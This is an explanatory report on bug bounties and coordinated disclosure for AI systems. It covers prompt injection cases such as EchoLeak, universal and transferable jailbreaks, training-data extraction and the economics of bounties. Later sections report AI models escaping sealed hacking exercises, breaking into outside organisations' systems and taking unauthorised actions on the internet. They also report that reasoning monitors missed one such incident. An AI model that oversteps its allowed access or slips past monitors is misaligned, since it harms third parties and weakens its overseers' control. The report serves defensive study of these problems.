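# Shared Bug Bounties and Coordinated Disclosure of Vulnerabilities in AI Systems

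## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and who looks for it

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or a deadline. Both practices come from ordinary software, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have adapted them for chatbots and the models underneath. Usually one developer runs a bounty for its own products. A shared programme is a bounty, contest or reporting scheme that covers several developers' systems or is funded by several organisations. The basic argument for sharing is that some flaws affect many developers' products at once, but a report to one company's bounty does not automatically reach the others.

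In this report, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property of a system, such as who may read data or take actions. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a system's safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in answer to an innocent question has a flaw, though probably not a vulnerability. Usage in the field is looser. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, also treats "flaw" as the broadest term, but it defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" in identical words and distinguishes them only by whether security people or safety engineers use them.

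### Three layers

An AI product consists of ordinary software, a model inside it, and safeguards that limit what the model will produce. These parts fail in different ways.

A bug in Meta's chatbot is an example of a software vulnerability. On 26 December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security testing firm AppSecure, told Meta that users of Meta AI could read other people's private prompts and the answers to them. TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts* explained that Meta's servers were not checking whether users were authorized to see this material. The language model was not involved, and any web company in the past 25 years could have had the same kind of flaw. *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025) relayed a TechCrunch report that Meta fixed the bug on 24 January 2025, paid Hodkasia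 $10,000 and found no sign that anyone had abused it.

The model itself introduces newer vulnerabilities, chiefly prompt injection, in which text placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a more serious case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract confidential data without the victim doing anything. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), the security firm Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and Microsoft patched it before the public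 advisory of 11 June. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched another Copilot data leak, found by the firm Varonis, in August 2026.

A model can also reveal text it was trained on. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from one commercial model and 4% of it from another. Attackers may also want to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them has the model. The flaw that exposes the weights can be in the software that runs the model. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, has described six vulnerabilities in SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server, and one consequence was exposure of the weights.

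Safeguards on content are the last layer. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. A jailbreak can also be transferable, meaning that it works on models from more than one developer. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services vulnerable to the first jailbreak and seven vulnerable to the second, among them ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

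### Why jailbreaks fit badly into rules made for software

People still disagree about whether any of this needs new rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two positions. One is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a system has inferred from data rather than instructions a programmer wrote. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data exposes a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection (an old trick for slipping database commands into a web form) or by prompt injection.

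The outcome view seems right about what to count, and it easily covers EchoLeak, but it offers little help with repair. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and advises designers to limit what a model could do if an attack succeeds.

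People disagree even about whether the outcome of a jailbreak is a security failure. A jailbreak breaches the developer's own content policy, but it doesn't break into anyone's account and need not leak data. Developers differ on whether such breaches belong in a security programme, and many exclude them. When CERT/CC sent two jailbreaks to the companies concerned, DeepSeek's was the only reply it could publish. DeepSeek called the matter "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC's published note therefore lists DeepSeek among the affected services in one place and marks it "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak in another. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own and was more concerned that they worked nearly everywhere.

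Chance also makes flaws in AI models harder to reproduce. Anyone who repeats the steps that expose a missing permission check will see the bug, but model behaviour is learned and probabilistic. In the book experiments, the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the 258th attempt and those of GPT-4.1 on the 5,179th, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. (Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against ranking them.) A developer's analyst who tried the same attack a dozen times on GPT-4.1 would very likely have failed to reproduce the result and might have closed the report. This makes it harder to triage reports, which involves checking whether each one is valid, new and serious, and sending it to those who can fix the problem.

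The fixes also differ. Meta fixed its bug by making the server check permissions. A jailbreak may have no faulty line of code to change, so the developer filters what goes in or comes out, or retrains the model. How well this works is disputed. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which is part of its case against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be true, since blocking one class leaves the others. Ahmed and colleagues told four developers about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Three acknowledged the message, and after the 90 days the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

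A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface by late November 2025, though not necessarily because of a vulnerability. Meta, by contrast, lets anyone download the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, from which researchers had earlier extracted entire books. Meta can train a better successor, but it cannot recall or alter the copies already on other people's machines.

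Sometimes it is unclear whom to tell about a vulnerability. CERT/CC once published a warning that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), since revised online, asks who should have received that report. The inventors of the algorithm had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

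The software process can still be useful for jailbreaks. CERT/CC notified OpenAI of a ChatGPT jailbreak in December 2024. OpenAI mitigated it and thanked the person who reported it, according to Cullen's resulting note.

### How software arrived at coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a vulnerability in a program has to decide whom to tell. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes the options and the case for each. Some keep the vulnerability fully secret in the hope that attackers will not find it, which also spares the maker bad press. Nobody has good data on how well secrecy works, because the cases stay hidden. A maker can instead warn its customers privately, which is reasonable if it knows them all but unworkable for widely used or open-source software. Full disclosure means publishing everything immediately, often with working attack code. Its defenders say that users deserve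 to know their exposure, that other researchers can check the claim, and that public pressure gets things fixed. Partial disclosure gives users enough information to protect themselves but withholds the details most useful to an attacker.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw and keeps it from the public for an agreed period, called an embargo, after which the facts are published. A third party, called a coordinator, often helps by taking in reports, notifying affected organisations and arranging the timing of publication.

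CERT/CC was the first body of this kind. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through research and defence computers on the early internet. As a result, the Computer Emergency Response Team began at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced the team a month later and argued that networks and machines had become so varied that "no single organization" could keep enough expertise in-house to respond on its own.

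CERT/CC's best-known rule took effect in October 2000. It committed the centre to publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Its staff argued that a shorter deadline would not speed up repairs, because 45 days was already "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization". They thought permanent secrecy would fail too, because finders who saw nothing happen would publish on their own to force the maker to act. CERT/CC also refused to distribute attack code, because it believed that far more people suffer from it than benefit.

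CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has this rule, but allows earlier publication if attacks are under way and later publication if a standard has to change. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, allows 90 days, the period Ahmed and colleagues also used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the whole practice a "hard-won compromise" between researchers and vendors, but people still disagree about how long the embargo should be.

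A report from 2026 shows the steps, including what happens when a maker does not answer. Alon Shakevsky reported three more vulnerabilities in SGLang to CERT/CC, two of which could let an attacker run code on the server. CERT/CC's analysts first try to verify a report and decide whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the vulnerabilities are minor or staff are short of time. CERT/CC accepted this one and notified SGLang's maintainers on 2 April, which started the countdown to public disclosure.

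Normally, the maker and CERT/CC would then develop and test a patch and pass it privately to other firms that build on the product, but the maintainers never replied. When that happens, CERT/CC's procedure is to try to warn those firms, send the maker a reminder and proceed without a reply. Each vulnerability gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same problem. The maker and the finder normally see a draft a week or two before publication. On 18 May, day 46, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) without a patch and told users to keep the program away from untrusted networks. In another CERT/CC note on the program, Cullen reported that the maintainers had begun reworking the code, though nothing on record ties that work to the publicity.

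### Four ways to organise the search

The four arrangements that recur below differ in who pays, who can look inside the system, who is told about a finding, and who decides whether to make it public.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the internals | Who learns of a finding | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal security work | The developer, in salaries and contracts | Staff, and contractors as far as the developer allows | The developer | The developer |
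| One developer's bug bounty | The developer, for each valid report | Usually only the developer; finders test the product from outside | The finder and the developer | The developer, if its terms require consent; otherwise both agree on timing |
| Shared programme | Several developers, or an outside sponsor | Usually only each developer; some programmes arrange more | The organiser, and the developers its rules name | The programme's rules settle it |
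| Independent coordinator | Often a government | Usually only each developer; the coordinator works from the report | Every affected organisation it can reach, then the public | The coordinator for its own advisory; the finder can still publish |

In internal security work, a developer's own staff and the contractors it directs search for flaws. Unlike almost everyone else, they can read code and logs, examine the weights and test a model before release. But CERT/CC writes in its guide that makers have "no monopoly" on discovery, and Longpre and colleagues write that developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee every setting in which people will use them.

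Bug bounties usually don't give outside researchers access to a system's internals. Like most of these researchers, Ahmed and colleagues could only send prompts and read replies. Some developers offer no bounty and run only a vulnerability disclosure programme, which provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws but no payment. Either kind of programme may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers or close their accounts if they follow the stated rules in good faith. A company may also run several channels. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* sends reports of unauthorised access to data to a separate security bounty and leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems. The four belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted reports only about the company's own products, while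 the other eight, run by coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies, accepted reports about anyone's products.

Shared programmes have no standard form, and some plans for them also include coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers at the same time under a limited embargo, and pay finders from a fund to which the developers contribute. The developers would then be paying the body that judges how serious their own failures are, which is a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than they have now, when they grade those failures themselves.

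An independent coordinator such as CERT/CC does not depend on the companies in that way. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors CERT/CC, and finders get credit but no bounty. CERT/CC may also tell more people before publication, including anyone it trusts who can help with a solution. These often include makers whose products turn out to be unaffected. One October 2026 entry in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* names Go, OpenSSL, Apple and three others over a shared inconsistency. CERT/CC makes the final decision on what appears on its site, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

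## When many outside searchers find more than one inside team

Bug bounties, shared programmes and independent coordinators all rely on people who know less about a system than its developer does. The usual argument for relying on them is that there are many of them and they don't all look in the same place. Simple probability shows when that argument holds.

### The chance that somebody finds a flaw

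Suppose several people look for the same flaw, and person i finds it with probability pᵢ. If they search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on. The chance that at least one person finds it is what remains:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inside team has a 0.30 chance of finding a certain flaw and each of 200 outsiders has a 0.005 chance. Any one outsider is 60 times less likely than the team to find it. But the chance that all 200 miss it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 0.63. It takes 72 such outsiders to match the team. A developer that uses both the team and the 200 outsiders has a 0.74 chance of finding the flaw. Returns diminish, since another 200 outsiders would raise the crowd's chance only from 0.63 to 0.87.

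This result depends heavily on the outsiders succeeding or failing independently of one another. Suppose all 200 use the same tool, and there is only a one in five chance that the tool can detect this flaw. If it can, each outsider finds the flaw with probability 0.025; otherwise nobody does. Each person's overall chance is still 0.005, but the crowd's chance drops to about 0.20, which is worse than the inside team's. Adding ten thousand more people with the same tool would hardly change that. Most of the time the developer would receive no reports, and otherwise it would receive about five reports of the same flaw.

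Inside access can also reverse the result. If reading the code and logs raises the team's chance of finding a flaw from 0.30 to 0.70, the team beats even 200 independent outsiders. Some flaws are hard to detect from outside, and if each outsider's chance is 0.0005, the whole crowd finds the flaw less than 10% of the time. A crowd therefore has no general advantage, because the result depends on how many people search, how differently they work and how much they can see. The formula also leaves out the cost of searching.

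### What software bounties have bought

The best-known cost comparison, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties. Chrome's cost about $580,000 and paid 501 rewards, or roughly $1,160 per reward. Firefox's cost about $570,000 and paid 190, or roughly $3,000 per reward. The bounties produced 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

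According to SecurityWeek, the researchers calculated that bounties cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a $100,000 salary with 50% overhead. Each bounty program therefore cost about as much as one developer and accounted for roughly a quarter of the browser's patched vulnerabilities. To match Chrome's program, that developer would have had to find a new vulnerability about every two days for three years.

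This is good evidence that the bounties were a bargain for Google and Mozilla, but it doesn't show that outsiders are more productive per hour than employees. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward received only one, and that bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job. Unlike employees, bounty hunters aren't paid for weeks in which they find nothing.

Besides rewards, a company must pay staff to check every report. At Google, most reports lead to no bug, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Most of the browsers' patched vulnerabilities also came from sources other than bounty programs. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) summarises the browser study as finding that insiders reported most vulnerabilities overall, although by 2012 outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical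 ones.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) concluded more broadly that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. They applied instrumental variables, a statistical technique for separating cause from coincidence, to a large dataset from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has an interest in that conclusion.

### Why programmes need new people

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on HackerOne. A programme with twice as many searchers had about 2.1 times as many valid bugs. This is compatible with the diminishing returns in the formula, because the formula is about one flaw and a real product has many, some much harder to find than others. Cause may also run the other way, because a product full of bugs attracts people. The data record rewards,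 so they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing.

Individual hunters face falling returns within a single programme. Maillart and colleagues estimated that when a hunter finds k bugs in one programme, the total reward grows as k^1.40, but the chance of finding that many shrinks as k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as k^−0.45, and at ten bugs it is about a third of what it was at one. Across all 35 programmes together, the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19, so a hunter who has already searched one programme thoroughly does better to move to another than to keep searching the first.

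Accordingly, hunters' finds peak within weeks of a programme's launch and then decline. A programme ten times as old as another receives them at about 40% of the rate, though Twitter's rate stayed nearly constant. In the simplest version of the team's regression, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. A new shared programme for AI models would presumably also draw some of its searchers from existing bounties, so not all of its findings would be a net gain.

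Maillart and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that each person has particular skills, finds the bugs those skills can reach and then slows down. They therefore advise programmes to recruit newcomers rather than try to keep past stars. They also question Uber's plan to use its bounty to find people to hire, since hunters who don't expect a job might lose interest. If they are right, a large crowd is useful mainly because its members have different skills.

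### How often two people find the same bug

If hunters really look in different places, they should seldom report the same bug. Two studies from 2017 measured this and got different answers.

Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 records of vulnerabilities, nearly all rated high or critical, from Chrome, Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL (only two of 57). For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

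The other study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. They measured how often someone else found and publicly disclosed the underlying vulnerability. This happened to 0.87% of the group's stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

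Much of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Herr and colleagues studied bugs that people had reported to the maker, while RAND's sample contained only vulnerabilities that specialists had turned into working attacks. These specialists may use different methods and look for different things than people who report bugs publicly. Easier bugs seem to collide more often. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe bugs but 28.1% of those one severity level down.

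The two studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted any vulnerability reported by two different parties, while RAND counted only public disclosures of vulnerabilities its one private group already knew about. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could calculate a true collision rate from such data without knowing what every other private group had found. That seems right, so 5.76% is a minimum for this stockpile.

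The higher estimate is probably too low as well. Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only until a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a bug that is already public. The records were also incomplete. For example, two parties found the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's list credits only one.

Even so, both studies suggest that most serious software bugs had a single known finder, which fits the idea that members of a varied crowd find different bugs. Ablon and Bogart also warned that if many researchers used the same techniques, their findings could overlap a lot, even for deeply buried vulnerabilities.

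Something like this has happened to Linux, where many people now use large language models to search the kernel, the core of the operating system. Willy Tarreau, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, wrote that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day. He said that most were correct and that duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, also saw different groups report the same issue within a few days. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

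Duplicates alone don't prove that searchers have stopped being independent. If better tools raise everyone's chance of finding a bug, more people will find the same one even if their methods are completely different. But the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation says that bugs found with AI surface with several researchers at once, often on the same day, which suggests a shared method. Both explanations are probably right. The tools find many more real bugs, but each extra person who runs them adds less than the formula would predict.

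Overlap also affects how much a report is worth. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi et al., 2023) argues that the value depends partly on how likely an attacker is to find the bug before the company finds and fixes it. Reporting a bug that no attacker would ever have found is worth little to a defender. The paper therefore argues that bounties should steer outsiders towards the kinds of vulnerabilities that attackers are likely to exploit. So a second report of the same bug, though it adds nothing to the count, is evidence that the bug is easy to find and that the maker should fix it quickly. The kernel's documentation goes further and tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as already public.

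Overlap also makes embargoes harder to keep. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes how a second discovery of a Linux vulnerability led to its early disclosure.

### What carries over to AI models

Piao and colleagues think it is unclear whether bounties will work as well for AI-specific vulnerabilities as they have for software. The probability argument applies to anything people can search for, but the software studies are a weaker guide to AI vulnerabilities.

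One is access. Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL are wholly or largely open source, so outsiders could read most of the code that employees read. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot usually see only its replies, which should give the developer's staff a bigger advantage than browser makers' staff had. The HackerOne results are more relevant here because outsiders still found many vulnerabilities at companies such as Twitter, whose own code was mostly closed to them.

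Chance also plays a larger part. The book-extraction experiments showed that safeguards that hold hundreds of times can still fail on a later attempt. The discovery formula applies to attempts as well as to people. If a single attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have a 0.63 probability of succeeding at least once, the same as the 200 outsiders. One person with a script can therefore find as much as a large group, and a developer can run the script on its own machines without paying a bounty. But repeated attempts won't give the developer an approach that none of its staff has thought of.

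The software studies also rely on bugs being countable. Finifter and colleagues could calculate a cost per bug because a browser bug is usually a distinct mistake that one patch removes. A jailbreak may have hundreds of variants, and it isn't obvious whether two of them are one flaw or two. That makes cost per flaw a poor measure for comparing AI bounties, and a developer can raise or lower its figure by changing how it groups reports.

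On the other hand, Maillart and colleagues' advice about timing may suit AI models well. They recommend pointing hunters to major updates, where new bugs are likely and the easy ones haven't been found yet. AI developers replace their models often, and each new model gives old and new hunters a fresh start.

The last difference matters most for shared programmes. Most software bugs affect one product, though some, such as bugs in OpenSSL, affect many websites. The discovery of a transferable jailbreak can be useful to half a dozen competing companies, and somebody has to decide which of them pays for it.

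### Who pays for a flaw that affects everyone

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finding a transferable flaw costs $50,000, and that the flaw will cost each of four developers $20,000 if nobody finds it. No single developer will pay for the search, because it would spend $50,000 to save $20,000. If all four split the bill, each pays $12,500 and comes out $7,500 ahead. But a developer can come out $20,000 ahead by contributing nothing while the other three pay, which economists call free-riding.

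| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $12,500 | $7,500 | – |
| Three | $16,667 | $3,333 | $20,000 |
| Two | $25,000 | −$5,000 | $20,000 |
| One | $50,000 | −$30,000 | $20,000 |

The search can continue if one of the four developers free-rides, and each would like to be that one. But if two stay out, the other two have no reason to go on, so nobody searches and all four lose $20,000.

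In theory, pledges that bind only if all four developers sign would prevent free riding, because a developer that refused would get neither the search nor the saving. But any one of them could hold out for a discount. Alternatively, the fund could share its findings only with members. A developer that stayed out could then no longer free ride, but its users would remain exposed, and the members' advantage would end when the flaw became public.

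Coordinated disclosure works against such a rule. A government-sponsored coordinator like CERT/CC tries to warn everyone affected, whether or not they have contributed anything. This is better for users, but it lets a developer expect the warning for free. Pooled money has paid for some bounties in ordinary software, including HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, but TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable* lists that programme among those that have closed or cut back.

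Real developers have unequal stakes, which can help. If one of the four stood to lose $60,000, it would pay for the whole search itself. That may be unfair, because the others would benefit at its expense, but the flaw would still get found.

A harder problem is that the example counts only the developers' own losses. If a jailbreak helps someone commit a crime, much of the harm falls on people who are not customers of any AI company. The four developers might rationally refuse to spend $100,000 to prevent millions of dollars of damage, and pooling their money would not change that. Getting the work funded would take an outside sponsor, or a law that made the developers bear more of the cost of the damage.

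### The hunter's odds

Bounties normally pay only the first person to report a bug, so a hunter's expected reward for a given bug is the prize multiplied by the chance of being the first to find it. If the same 200 outsiders are offered $10,000, the probability that one of them collects it is 0.63, and each can expect about $32 if all are equally fast. A hunter searching alone could expect $50. If all 200 share one tool, as in the earlier example, each can expect only $10, even though nobody has become worse at searching. A real product has many bugs, so actual earnings would be higher, but the proportions would be similar.

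A shared method therefore hurts both sides, since the developer learns of fewer flaws and the hunters earn less. Private reporting makes this worse. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* points out that people who send reports to the kernel's private list can't see what others have already sent. A hunter can spend a week on a bug that someone else has already reported.

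One proposal, which Maillart and colleagues trace to auction economics, is to start with a low reward and raise it steadily until someone reports a bug. Hunters then have a reason to keep looking after the easy bugs are gone, and one who holds a bug back for a higher price risks losing the reward to a rival. Setting the starting price and the rate of increase is difficult, however, because the organiser doesn't know how much work finding a bug will take or how many people are looking. Hunters can also sell to others, and Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes far more.

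A simpler remedy is to pay more. In July 2024 Google raised the top rewards in its main bounty by about 200%, after leaving them largely unchanged since 2013. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, analysed 957 vulnerabilities that 487 people had reported there in 2023 and 2024, and compared the trend with the trend in Google bounties whose rewards stayed the same. Reports of high-value bugs increased. Some came from experienced hunters who shifted their attention to more serious targets, and some from skilled newcomers. The effect of the higher rewards is hard to isolate, because Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024 and bugs can take months to find.

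Google was also the only large company to raise its rewards in this period, as Wang and colleagues note, so some of the extra effort may have come from researchers who would otherwise have worked on other companies' bounties. If every developer raised its rewards, they might spend much of the money bidding for the same people. A single shared prize for a flaw that affects several developers would avoid some of that bidding and could be larger than any one of them would offer alone.

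## What a developer's own security work can and cannot find

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a released chatbot. Other flaws turn up only in training runs, internal tests or unreleased models. Each outsider's chance of finding those, pᵢ in the crowd formula, is zero, so adding more outsiders doesn't help.

### What insiders can see and do

A developer's staff can examine the training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), as well as the code, logs and weights. They can also switch off the model's safeguards, and often do when testing its hacking ability, to measure the model and not the filters around it. A bounty hunter normally tests the model with its filters on, and may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter refused a request.

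Insiders can also act on what they find. An employee can often get a badly configured server fixed the same day, while outsiders, like the researchers who extracted books from commercial models, can only notify the developer and wait.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a misconfiguration let a Claude model reach the real internet from a hacking exercise that was supposed to be sealed off,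 and the model broke into outside organisations' systems.

These were flaws even though no attacker took part, and outsiders would have struggled to find them. The models were running without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products, and one was an internal research model that the public couldn't use. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

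The first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, dates this second account to 9 September.

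No outside programme could have searched on this scale. But Anthropic had held the record of the January incident for about seven months, and it needed outside prompting twice to uncover everything. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search, and the work for METR turned up the transcripts that search had missed. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair because nobody affected had complained. Members of Congress were more critical, noting in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

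It probably helped that OpenAI's disclosure was specific. A company with hundreds of millions of transcripts has to know what to look for, and software can help check whether a model reached the internet from a sealed test. Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

Two developers can also have the same problem without either knowing that the other has it. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises built by the testing firm Irregular. OpenAI has reported that its models also reached the public internet during tests that Irregular ran and had meant to isolate. Each developer's records covered only its own models, so Irregular was better placed than either developer to notice the pattern.

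### Explaining what went wrong

Once Anthropic had the transcripts, it could run experiments that nobody outside the company could have run. Its researchers restarted models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the evidence they were given to see whether their behavior changed. They also examined activity inside the models and reviewed training data going back to the Claude 4 series. In a simulated version of one incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even with this access, Anthropic found no single root cause.

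Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed considerably, however. In July, it judged them to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models act as their developer intends). The models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and been reckless. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

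Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the milder account stood for about six weeks. Outsiders could do little to test it because the company was withholding most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. This problem is common when a developer investigates itself. Its staff may be honest and still settle too quickly on an explanation that suits the company, while the people most likely to object can't see the evidence.

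### Where inside access falls short

Insiders can search only what the company has kept in a usable form. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example. For nearly a year, from May 2025 to April 2026, certain safeguards did not run on conversations in the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no warning about anything the filters would have caught. To find it, someone would have had to go back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own report.

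A team can also fail to think of the right test. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that misbehaviour this serious was possible. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, which will help with this flaw but not with flaws nobody has thought of. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

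More computing power doesn't necessarily add variety to a review. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its surroundings were simulated. The review of 9.2 million transcripts also used Claude to judge other Claude models. It found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but that is weaker evidence that it would catch incidents of a kind Claude tends to misread, since every copy of the reviewer would probably make the same mistake.

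Other organisations sometimes find problems that the developer hasn't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one further incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute, which unlike Anthropic had deliberately allowed internet access, reported the incident on 4 August.

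### Four models under the same attacks

A developer's staff also have trouble judging how their safeguards compare with competitors'. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, argues that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which can show improvement but not whether the model is secure by anyone else's standard.

FAR.AI tested flagship models from four developers in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 attacks that combined known jailbreak techniques. Software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. The harmful requests covered five threat areas: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. FAR.AI first tried the attacks on small samples of requests and moved the ones that did well to larger samples. An attack counted as a universal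 jailbreak if it ultimately worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
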